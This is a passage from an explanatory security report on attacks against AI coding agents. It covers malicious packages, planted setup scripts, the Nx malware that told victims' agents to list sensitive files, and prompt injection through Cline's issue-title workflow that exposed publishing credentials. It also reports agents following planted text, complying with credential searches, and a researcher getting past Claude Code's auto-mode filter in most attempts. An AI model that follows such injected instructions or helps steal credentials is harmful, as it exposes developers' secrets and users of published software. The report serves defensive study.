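The experiment gives weaker evidence about why the frameworks differ. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's success with the local registry to a checkpoint before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on warning signs it has detected. They credit Copilot CLI's success with the internet registry to security guidance in its standing instructions to the model. Both explanations are plausible, but the frameworks differ in their instructions, tools and approval systems, and the researchers did not vary these separately. The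 runs were also non-interactive, so no person could use the checkpoint.

### Warnings that arrive too late

Agents often noticed that a package name was wrong only after trying to install it. In the four name scenarios with ten packages, they tried to install a wrong package in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they corrected or flagged the name afterwards. If an attacker had registered the name, the install script could have copied the developer's credentials by then, and removing the package would not undo that. Agents may have made some of these corrections only because the install command failed, and in a real attack it would not fail.

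A late warning is more useful when a genuine package has a known flaw. The flaw does nothing until the program uses the affected code, so the developer still has time to upgrade. Opus gave such a warning in 28 of 30 runs under Claude Code and 15 of 30 under Copilot CLI. The other seven pairings never gave one.

The package manager can also affect whether the developer hears about a flaw. In a separate test, the researchers told Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions from each of the Python, npm and Cargo registries. The Python and Cargo installers print no security warnings, and neither model mentioned any of the flaws in those packages. The npm installer prints a security report after installation. Opus passed this on in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one. In the other 19, the developer would have learned more by running the command and reading the output.

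### Security prompts and a check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf next added security instructions to the request. They tested three models under Codex CLI on the project whose dependency file named an untrusted registry, with 15 runs per instruction. Without a security instruction, the models caught none of the attacks. They caught 33% with a general reminder to be careful, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with a specific rule about untrusted sources.

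The baseline of zero probably exaggerates the improvement, since the same three models had caught this attack in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment. The instructions still made a large difference, but only to the problem they named, and none of them led the models to refuse a version with a known flaw. A prompt can make a model use what it knows if the prompt's author has anticipated the right danger. When the researchers told Sonnet to check versions instead, it refused the flawed package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

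Sonnet also detected the attack when asked afterwards. It installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time the user casually asked for a security review. A developer can then replace stolen credentials, but a review after installation can't prevent the theft.

The researchers therefore wrote an automatic check, about 400 lines of code, that examines Claude Code's install commands before they run and does not rely on the model's judgement. It compares each package name with those of popular packages and looks up whether the package exists and how old it is. It also inspects the sources, including any named inside dependency files, and searches a public database for known flaws. If anything fails, the check blocks the command and gives the agent the reason.

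The check caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios the researchers tried it on. It missed the error message that recommended an unrelated package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks legitimate, but every model had rejected that recommendation without the check. The check also caught the versions with known flaws, which no model had refused. Together, the check and the models' own refusals covered all 11 scenarios.

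This is a promising result for a simple program, but Bagmar and Saraf tested it on the same scenarios they had built it to catch, and it may do much worse on new attacks. It reads only the install command and any files the command points to, so it can miss packages that some common tools install without naming them there. The researchers recommend that a finished version examine the full set of packages about to be installed.

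The check's name and source tests also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, each because its name was one character away from another popular name. A project using 100 packages picked at random from that list would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer could approve those five packages once and not see the warning again.

Popular packages are an easy test because they are old and well known. The figure also excludes the search for known flaws, which would interrupt people more often. The researchers estimate that about 155,000 public repositories specify a recent vulnerable version of one of just 20 Python packages. Most of the resulting alarms would be correct, but they would still stop a developer who only wanted to get an old project running.

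### Versions that agents choose themselves

In the experiment, the project had already specified the vulnerable version, but agents also choose versions themselves when they add or update a package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to dependency files in pull requests to popular GitHub projects. Agents picked a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of their additions and updates, compared with 1.64% for humans.

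| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a patched version was available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of these, the fix needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |
| Removed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

A major upgrade is the most likely to break existing code, so the agents' choices were also harder to repair. Models may make these choices because they recall old version numbers from their training data, but Singla and colleagues did not test this. However, critical flaws, the most serious category, made up 23.3% of the flaws humans introduced, against 12.0% for agents.

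The two groups were probably doing different work. The human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, while the agents' averaged fewer than two. Some of the people may have been doing routine security updates, which would inflate the number of flaws they removed. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the tasks were comparable, and they treat the human figures as context. The totals show that agents regularly propose vulnerable versions in real projects when a patched one is available, but they can't show that people would have chosen better on the agents' tasks.

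### Two demonstrations with whole repositories

Bagmar and Saraf's agents never installed a package just because an error message recommended it, but an error message did help an attack succeed in a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe asking Claude Code to get a harmless-looking project running. The software stopped with an error until the user completed a setup step, so Claude Code completed it. The step ran a script that fetched a command from outside the repository and executed it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's account.

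The difference is probably due to the documentation. In Bagmar and Saraf's scenario, the error message recommended a package that the project's files did not mention, and the agents treated this as suspicious. In the 0DIN project, the README and the error message described the same step, so the request looked consistent. Checking a project's files against each other offers little protection when one attacker wrote them all.

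As Hall and Engelbrecht argue, scanners and reviewers could not have found the malicious command, because it was never in the repository. A careful reviewer could still have noticed that the script ran whatever it downloaded. The demonstration is a single case with no success rate, and a person following the README by hand would have run the same script. The researchers want agents to show what a setup step will run, including anything it downloads, and advise developers to treat setup instructions from strangers as untrusted code. Neither their post nor eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic, although the eWeek article points to the company's guidance on restricting an agent's access to files and the network.

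*TrustFall*, an attack that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026, shows that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI can start helper programs defined by a project as soon as the developer confirms that the folder is trustworthy. In all four, "yes" is the default answer, so pressing Enter is enough. The helper then runs with the developer's full privileges before the model has done anything, so even a model that recognised every malicious package would not stop it.

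Gemini CLI shows the developer the helpers' names, Cursor CLI warns about helpers in general terms, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI ask only whether the developer trusts the folder. Older versions of Claude Code warned that helpers could run code and let the developer open the project without them, but version 2.1 removed both the warning and the option.

Claude Code doesn't show the question when it runs in an automated build, where nobody is there to answer. If the build processes pull requests from outsiders, a stranger can run a program with access to the build system's credentials.

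Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. In its view, a developer who chooses to trust a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, including its helpers. In October 2025, it had fixed a related flaw that let helpers start before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* says that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Adversa AI chose not to report the behaviour separately to the other vendors because it considers it a shared convention rather than one company's mistake.

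Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where its security boundary lies, but argues that the question does not make clear what developers are agreeing to. Adversa AI sells AI security services and benefits from attention to such problems, but its criticism of the wording is persuasive because an earlier version of Claude Code gave the missing information.

Anthropic gave a similar answer about auto mode, in which software decides whether Claude Code may proceed. The researcher Rehberger paraphrased the company as calling auto mode a convenience with a best-effort filter, not a security guarantee. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger got past auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts, testing three variants five times each. Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox and controlling their network access.

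## The Nx compromise of August 2025: malware that used the victim's own coding agents

Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects, mostly in JavaScript. Users install it about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. The packages stole credentials in the usual ways, but they also started any coding agents they found on the machine and asked them to look for sensitive files. The malware was already running on the victim's machine, so it could instruct the agent directly, whereas in the experiments with tampered projects the attacker had to wait for an agent to read a malicious file.

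### How the attacker got the publishing credential

Anyone can propose a change to Nx through a pull request, and software checks each one automatically. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account of the incident, traces the theft to a check on the pull request's title. A flaw in the check let commands hidden in the title run with the permissions of the Nx repository rather than those of the person who wrote them.

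Two settings let the attacker turn this flaw into a serious breach. First, the project's automation could change the repository as well as read it. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but older ones, including Nx, kept the previous setting. Second, other programs could start the publishing workflow. The attacker used the flaw to add a malicious script to the repository, then started the publishing workflow with that script in place. The script copied Nx's npm token, which the workflow could access.

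The token let the attacker publish Nx packages without going through the project's release pipeline. The malicious packages lacked the signed record of origin that packages from the pipeline carried. Its absence helped the Nx team work out what had happened, but did not protect users, because npm also installs packages without that record. The malicious versions stayed available for four hours. Nx has since replaced the stored token with trusted publishing, and a person now has to approve each release.

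### What the malicious versions did

As soon as a developer or build server installed the package, an install script stole GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, where developers often keep keys. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, says the malware also targeted cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers. According to outside research GitGuardian cites, the malware also changed the victim's settings so that opening a new terminal window shut the computer down.

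The malware then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there. The data was encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who found it could read it. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attacker chose this method to avoid setting up a server that investigators could trace. The upload worked only on machines that had GitHub's command-line tool and permission to create a repository, so an unknown number of other people may have run the malware without leaking anything.

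Some victims had not chosen to install a new version of Nx. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team discovered early on 27 August that its extension for a popular code editor had been installing the malicious versions automatically. Five hours later, the team released a version of the extension without this feature.

Secrets also kept appearing after npm had removed the packages. The uploads that GitGuardian examined span about 15 hours, nearly four times as long as the packages were available on the registry. Copies that developers or their companies had already downloaded probably continued to run.

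### Private repositories made public

GitHub took down most of the repositories on 27 August. But taking down a repository does not revoke the tokens leaked in it, and Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked the next morning. That evening somebody began using them to log in to victims' accounts and make private repositories public. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed.

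GitGuardian found 82,901 further secrets in 2,399 of these repositories, including 11,168 that still worked. A theft of about 2,000 secrets had therefore led to a much larger one within two days. GitHub revoked most of the stolen tokens by the evening of 30 August, leaving about 5% valid. Doing so on the 27th would have prevented most of this second phase.

A smaller third phase began on 31 August, when two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. Almost 100 stolen npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis, and an attacker could have used any of them to try to compromise another package.

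Companies were slow to respond partly because they did not know about the theft. The stolen data appeared in developers' personal accounts, which employers do not monitor. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not heard of it.

### Reconciling the counts

The two companies that measured the damage arrived at different figures.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
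|---|---|---|
| First phase: extent | Over 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained secrets |
| First phase: distinct secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Second phase: private repositories exposed | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Victims with a coding agent installed | About 50% | 33% |

The figures in the first row count different things. GitGuardian's summary describes the 1,079 as developers' systems, but its analysis shows that they are repositories. One person could create several by running the package more than once. At least one upload was a joke that contained only a link to a Rick Astley song. GitGuardian also counted earlier than Wiz, which may explain part of the gap. Wiz had data on just over a thousand of the 1,700 users it counted, so a cautious estimate is that at least a thousand people leaked between 2,000 and 2,400 distinct secrets.

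For the second phase, GitGuardian's count is probably closer to the total than Wiz's lower figure, which Wiz presents as a minimum. GitGuardian used GitHub's public record of events, which has an entry each time a private repository becomes public. Timing can't explain the gap, because Wiz published later.

The share with an agent installed may also depend on whether systems or victims are counted. GitGuardian's 33% refers to systems and Wiz's 50% to victims, and a person with several machines may have an agent on only one. On either figure, the attacker could expect to find an agent on a large minority of machines.

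### How the agents responded

The malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it asked the agent to list files that might be worth stealing, without anyone approving the search. The malware then tried to upload the listed files itself. The attacker reworded the request twice during the attack, and according to Wiz one of the changes made the models more likely to refuse.

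GitGuardian counted 366 systems on which the malware targeted an agent. The agent produced the list on 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to model refusals, some of which included text describing the request as likely credential theft. But a missing list is not enough to determine why the agent failed, and Wiz found several causes other than refusal.

Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini could not, by default, read files outside its working folder. Other agents had no working login or had run out of credit. Many agents complied but searched only the folder containing Nx and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

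Wiz concludes that the agents led to data theft in under a quarter of cases. This figure is probably not comparable with GitGuardian's 26%, which covers only systems that had an agent. Wiz saw files leak in 250 cases in a sample of just over a thousand users, which suggests that its fraction covers all victims, including those without an agent. GitGuardian's 95 successes come to about 9% of all the repositories with secrets.

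An agent could succeed in this sense without finding anything valuable. The malware used the agents' lists to upload more than 20,000 files from 225 users, and Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in them. Most of these secrets were keys to AI services and cloud platforms. The attacker also sought wallets, but Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

### How much the agents added

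Judging by the measurements, the agents probably made little difference. Their searches found fewer than 100 of the more than 2,000 working secrets from the first phase, or less than 5%. Conventional code collected the GitHub tokens, which were all the attacker needed for the second phase. If none of the victims had had a coding agent, the attacker would still have exposed thousands of private repositories.

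The technique is worth taking seriously because of its potential rather than its results in this attack. An agent can adapt its search to an unfamiliar machine, as the assistant in the rule-file experiment did. Wiz adds that the approach may help malware avoid detection, since a request in ordinary language looks unlike the code that scanners are built to detect. But it also makes the malware less reliable, because the agent must be installed and logged in, and must not refuse the request.

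Some of those obstacles are probably smaller now. More developers use agents than in August 2025, and the models are better at long tasks. The attacker was also experimenting with the malware, using at least three versions in a few hours. But better models may be better at recognising theft. The Nx figures can't show which effect is larger, and the products involved have changed a great deal since.

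The agents' refusals helped in this incident, but GitGuardian was generous to call them a valuable security control. A model that refuses a quarter of such requests still accepts the other three quarters, and the attacker also keeps every token that the malware's conventional code has already found.

### The Bitwarden command-line tool, April 2026

Eight months later, attackers compromised another developer tool on npm, the command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden, and again took an interest in AI software. The tool lets programmers and build servers retrieve stored passwords. Bitwarden (2026) says a malicious version was available through npm for about an hour and a half on the evening of 22 April. The company connects the release to a wider series of attacks involving the security company Checkmarx, and says it found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' stored passwords.

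Bitwarden did not explain in its statement exactly how the attackers published the package. According to NewMaxx (2026), in *Bitwarden CLI 2026.4.0 Compromised on npm*, the security company Socket thinks they got in through a compromised component of Bitwarden's release pipeline. Tech Jacks Solutions likewise describes a hijacked publishing workflow. This would differ from the Nx attack, where the attacker took the token and published from outside. It would also be harder to spot, because a package from the genuine pipeline may carry a valid record of its origin.

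The malware ran during installation. Field Effect's *Bitwarden CLI compromised as part of supply-chain campaign* (2026) reports that it concentrated on credentials from developers' machines and build systems. As in the Nx attack, it put the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' accounts. VPNCentral's *Bitwarden CLI npm Package Compromised in Developer Credential Theft Attack*, citing research by OX Security, reports that this time the malware encrypted the data first, so other criminals could not simply read it.

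NewMaxx lists Claude as one of the malware's targets, and Tech Jacks Solutions lists the configuration of AI coding tools as at risk. These files can hold keys to the model provider and to other services the agent uses. The Nx malware gave agents a task, but neither source describes this malware doing so. On this evidence, the AI tools were another place to look for credentials, so a model's ability to refuse would have made no difference.

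The damage was probably much smaller than at Nx. A user who replied to Bitwarden's statement put the number of downloads at 334, but the company has not confirmed this in that thread.

### Binance's internal AI tool, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's report of 3 November describes months of preparation that involved one of the company's own AI tools.

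The first step, in June, was only loosely connected to AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that an engineer on the wallet team wanted to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program that engineers use to install all kinds of software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. The title overstates the role of vibe coding, because Homebrew is not specific to AI tools and the attackers still needed several other steps to reach any money.

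*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In September a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test onto a work computer, and malicious code ran while the engineer was setting up the test. On 20 October the attackers used that computer to access an internal AI tool, which they then used to compromise two more machines. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used the token to run a script that sent cryptocurrency out of Binance's wallets.

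According to the timeline, the hackers used the AI tool to get from one engineer's computer to two others, then used a stolen credential to reach the wallets. Constantin (2026) makes a broader claim in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the tool the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says of the other steps that "none of it required a model", which fits the timeline. Segal also calls this the first large incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools, but the Nx malware raised it fourteen months earlier.

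The published accounts omit most of what would be needed to compare the two cases, including what the tool was for, which model it used, what it could do on employees' computers and how the attackers used it. The attackers may have given it instructions, as the Nx malware did, stolen a credential that it held, or exploited an ordinary flaw in the software around the model. A more cautious model might have stopped the first, but not the other two.

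Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Its co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would tighten them again, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*. The tool may therefore have had more access than it needed, but Binance has not said that the looser permissions contributed to the theft.

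## The Cline compromise of February 2026: from an agent that reads bug reports to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers use from the command line or inside editors such as Visual Studio Code. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm that also installed a second AI agent. The attacker probably got in through a separate agent that Cline used to sort its bug reports. That agent read reports from anyone with a GitHub account.

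### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Cline's developers automate much of their work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs called workflows in response to events in a repository. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow that started Claude whenever somebody filed an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request. To save the maintainers time, Claude was meant to read the issue, look through the code and respond. Other GitHub Actions workflows built and published Cline.

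In *Clinejection*, security researcher Khan (2026) traced a route from that workflow to Cline's publishing credentials. The route began with the issue's title, which the workflow inserted directly into Claude's prompt, putting a stranger's text alongside Cline's instructions. When Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted text in every attempt.

The Nx attack also started with a title written by a stranger, but the Nx developers could fix the script that mishandled it. Cline's workflow had no equivalent bug to fix, because Claude had to read the title to do its job.

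Cline had also let Claude run any command, although sorting bug reports requires little more than reading files and adding labels. An attacker whose injection succeeded could therefore run a program on the machine GitHub had assigned to the job. In Khan's test, the program was in a package's install script, so Claude had no opportunity to examine it.

The bug-report workflow ran on a temporary machine and had no permission to change Cline's source code. The only credential an intruder could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's models. But workflows in a GitHub repository can share a cache, which stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Cline's release workflow, which published a test version every night, took packages from a cache that the bug-report workflow could write to, so an intruder in the bug-report workflow could leave tampered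 files for the release workflow.

The nightly workflow loaded those files in a job that also held publishing credentials. Cline's main release workflow did not use the cache, which should have limited the damage to test versions, but anyone with the nightly credentials could publish to all of Cline's users on the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm. The first two, which distribute Cline's editor extension, issue credentials for a publisher rather than a single product. On npm, the nightly and ordinary versions of the command-line tool were the same package.

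Khan demonstrated only the start of this route. The rest follows from Cline's configuration and from cache tampering Khan carried out in earlier research. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) accepts the analysis, describes the same route, and calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands).

### Five messages and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan then emailed one of Cline's developers, wrote to the chief executive on X and, on 7 February, sent a final email to the company. The only response was a ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after the first report, Khan published the findings, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

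Cline also replaced its publishing credentials for the two extension stores, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. When staff checked their work, npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens listed no active tokens because it did not show the exposed one.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every token, but it had not revoked the npm token. The sender's OpenVSX token may not have worked, since Cline maintains that it had replaced that token on 9 February. After the unauthorised release, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated the warning instead of assuming the token replacement was complete.

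### Eight hours on npm

The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC on 17 February (3:26 am in California). Cline later compared it with the previous release and found the program itself byte-for-byte identical. The attacker had changed the version number and added an install script that downloaded OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that the company's monitoring system detected the new install script, a manual upload from an ordinary account and a missing signed record of origin. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later, about eight hours after its release.

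By then npm had counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of affected people is probably lower, because mirrors and scanners add to the count and one person may install a package on several machines.

The accounts disagree about how Cline published releases before the incident. According to Likhith, all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, in which a release pipeline receives a short-lived credential instead of storing a permanent token. Cline lists publishing only this way among the changes it made after the incident. Both accounts could be partly right if Cline had adopted trusted publishing but kept an old token. Either way, npm still accepted the token, so trusted publishing could not protect users.

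### What is known about the attacker's route

Cline confirms that the vulnerable workflow existed, that an attacker could have used it to reach the publishing credentials, and that somebody used the unrevoked npm token on 17 February. It does not explicitly say that this attacker used the workflow to reach the credentials, and it names no suspect.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, while Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited it.

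The best evidence for that presumption predates the disclosure. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as a trace of Cacheract, Khan's own publicly released cache-tampering tool. Somebody had therefore probably tampered with the cache while the bug-report workflow was still running. Khan considers that workflow the most obvious way in, but could not establish that the intruder used it.

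It is also unclear whether the same person tampered with the cache, wrote the anonymous email and published version 2.3.0. An attacker who obtained the token another way could have published the same package. Prompt injection is still the most likely first step, given the open workflow, the damaged nightly jobs and the token they could expose.

### Why the harm was small

The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident low severity. OpenClaw is not malware, and both the advisory and Cline advise users to uninstall it if they didn't want it. Cline says nobody accessed users' data.

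Likhith is more concerned, calling OpenClaw dangerous to install without permission. It can run commands and read the whole disk, and is designed to keep running in the background, so it could remain after a user removed Cline. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in older versions that let outsiders take control. That flaw probably did not affect these victims, because the script specified the latest version of OpenClaw and its developers had fixed the flaw in release 2026.1.29. Neither Cline nor the advisory reports that anyone gave the installed agents instructions.

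The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw. The install script could have stolen credentials instead, as in the Nx compromise, and 4,000 downloads would have been enough for a serious theft. The attacker's reason for this choice is unknown. It may have been a joke, a demonstration or preparation for something that never happened.

Replacing the extension credentials also limited the damage. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and editors can update extensions automatically. If somebody stole the credentials for the extension stores around the end of January, they had about a week to publish a malicious update. Cline checked every release on its four distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February and found only one unauthorised release, version 2.3.0.

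In its first reply to Khan, Cline said that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But the approval step was inside the release pipeline, so it could not stop someone with the token from publishing outside it, as happened at Nx.

Cline's later changes address most of the steps in the attack. The company dropped the AI workflow and says that any future version will have read-only access and no ability to run commands. Publishing workflows no longer use the cache, and npm releases use only trusted publishing. Staff must now test that an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a dashboard. The company also began setting deadlines for answering security reports. Khan had recommended publishing nightly versions under separate names with their own credentials, but the post-mortem doesn't list this among the changes.

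### The same setting in Anthropic's example

By default, Anthropic's software for running Claude Code on GitHub lets only people with permission to change a repository start the agent. Cline could let strangers trigger Claude because the software has an option that removes this restriction. In its documentation, Anthropic described the option as risky and advised using it only for workflows with very limited permissions.

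Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues had the option switched on. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reports telling Anthropic about this on 17 January, exactly a month before the unauthorised Cline release. RyotaK says many projects inherited the weakness from the example. Nobody has published evidence that Cline's developers copied the example.

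Five days earlier, RyotaK had reported a more serious flaw that let outsiders trigger some workflows even with the option off. The software trusted all automated GitHub accounts, although anyone can create one. Anthropic also ran the software in the software's own repository, so an attacker could have altered its code and reached every project that depended on it.

Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days, but fixing the related problems took several more rounds, from February to April. It now hides a public summary that could leak secrets, removes credentials from the environment of commands that Claude starts, and ignores issues edited after a workflow begins. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and paid RyotaK $4,800. RyotaK still advises against the option, saying that the permission system is too fragile for text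 from strangers and that they have reported about 50 ways around it.

Microsoft (2026) found similar attempts at prompt injection in other public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one case, a request for a harmless-sounding feature led an agent to add hidden malicious code to a documentation page and propose the change. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was using it for practice. The code would have reached readers only if a maintainer or another automated job had accepted the proposal.

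Microsoft found another gap in Claude Code on GitHub in its own tests. Anthropic had isolated the commands that Claude ran, but its file-reading tool worked outside that isolation and could reach the workflow's secrets. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files six days later.

Microsoft recommends that no AI workflow combine three things: text from untrusted people, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. Cline's workflow had all three. Its GitHub token was restricted, but the agent could still use the cache to affect a job with far more power.

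### Black Hat 2026: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings. Witts (2026) observes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame careless customers.

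Meged describes the common fault as a failed handoff of trust. One part of the agent framework marks something as safe for one purpose, and another part later relies on that mark to do something more powerful. Cline's cache loosely fits this description because files that were good enough for sorting bug reports ended up in a job that could publish software.

| Agent | What the framework trusted too far | Severity score | Vendor's fix |
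|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A website approved in advance | 6.0 or 9.1 | Version 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI | Project folders, and commands outside the permitted list | 10.0 | Explicit trust for folders, and enforcement of the list |
| Codex | An instruction file that an earlier run could change | None given in press reports | Separate, isolated jobs |

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, the second and third each after Anthropic had repaired the one before. The table shows only the third. In the first, a filter with 23 checks passed text as harmless, but the program that received the text treated it as something to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's ability to run commands, but Meged extracted secrets with read operations that needed no approval. The third flaw involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code approved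 every page on the site in advance, including pages that an attacker controlled.

*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) links that identifier to the whole series of attacks on Claude Code, but the database entry covers only the leak through Hugging Face. Intruder, which tracks vulnerabilities, lists conflicting severity scores for it of 6.0 (medium) from GitHub's advisory and 9.1 (critical) from the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score is for an attack that needs particular conditions and some user involvement and only exposes data, while the higher score is for one that needs no user involvement and can also alter data. The scores also use different versions of the severity scale.

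Google's Gemini CLI had a more basic problem. When it ran unattended, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, even if the folder held a stranger's proposed changes. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), it also ignored the list of permitted commands when set to approve actions automatically, so a maintainer who meant to permit one harmless command could unknowingly permit every command.

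The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, who also found the problem. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how a public GitHub issue could lead to editing rights over a Google Cloud project. Those rights are worth more to an attacker than the key for Anthropic's models that Cline's agent held directly, which makes the maximum score easier to understand. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives what appears to be the folder flaw 10.0 on the current version of the scale but only 7.8 on an older one.

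Google released the fix in April, knowing that it would break some customers' workflows. Unattended runs now treat a folder as trusted only if it has been explicitly marked that way. This protects people who had never considered whether to trust a folder, but a maintainer whose workflow stops working may mark the folder as trusted and restore the old risk.

Meged attacked an OpenAI workflow that ran Codex twice in the same working folder to look for duplicate bug reports. An attacker could get the first run to change the instruction file, and the second run, which had greater privileges, would follow the file as if OpenAI had written it. OpenAI separated the two runs and documented the file as untrusted input. Underhill reports that the researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

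Customers get the fixes for Claude Code and Gemini CLI when they update the software. OpenAI's fix was a change to its own workflow, which others have to make themselves. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* says that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, and some of the owners may not know they need to change anything. Separately, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in agents but did not publicise the flaws.

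OpenAI's repository had another workflow in which Codex read bug reports, this time to label them. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described a route from that workflow, through a shared cache, towards the version of Codex that OpenAI publishes on npm. Khan had described the same kind of route at Cline nine months earlier.

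## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026: credential theft through a shared library

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that gives programs one interface to more than 100 AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI that stole credentials. The malware arrived as an update to a library that other software already relied on, so the attack did not depend on a model reading anything, unlike the one on Cline, where attackers probably got in through an agent that read a stranger's text.

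### A library next to the keys

LiteLLM usually runs with access to at least one model provider's API key. Companies can also run it as a gateway, a server that takes requests from many employees and programs, forwards them to the providers and tracks spending. The gateway holds keys for everyone who uses it, and an ordinary bug can expose them. Six days before the attack, the LiteLLM project reported that some custom safety filters could make the gateway copy whole request headers, including API keys, into its logs.

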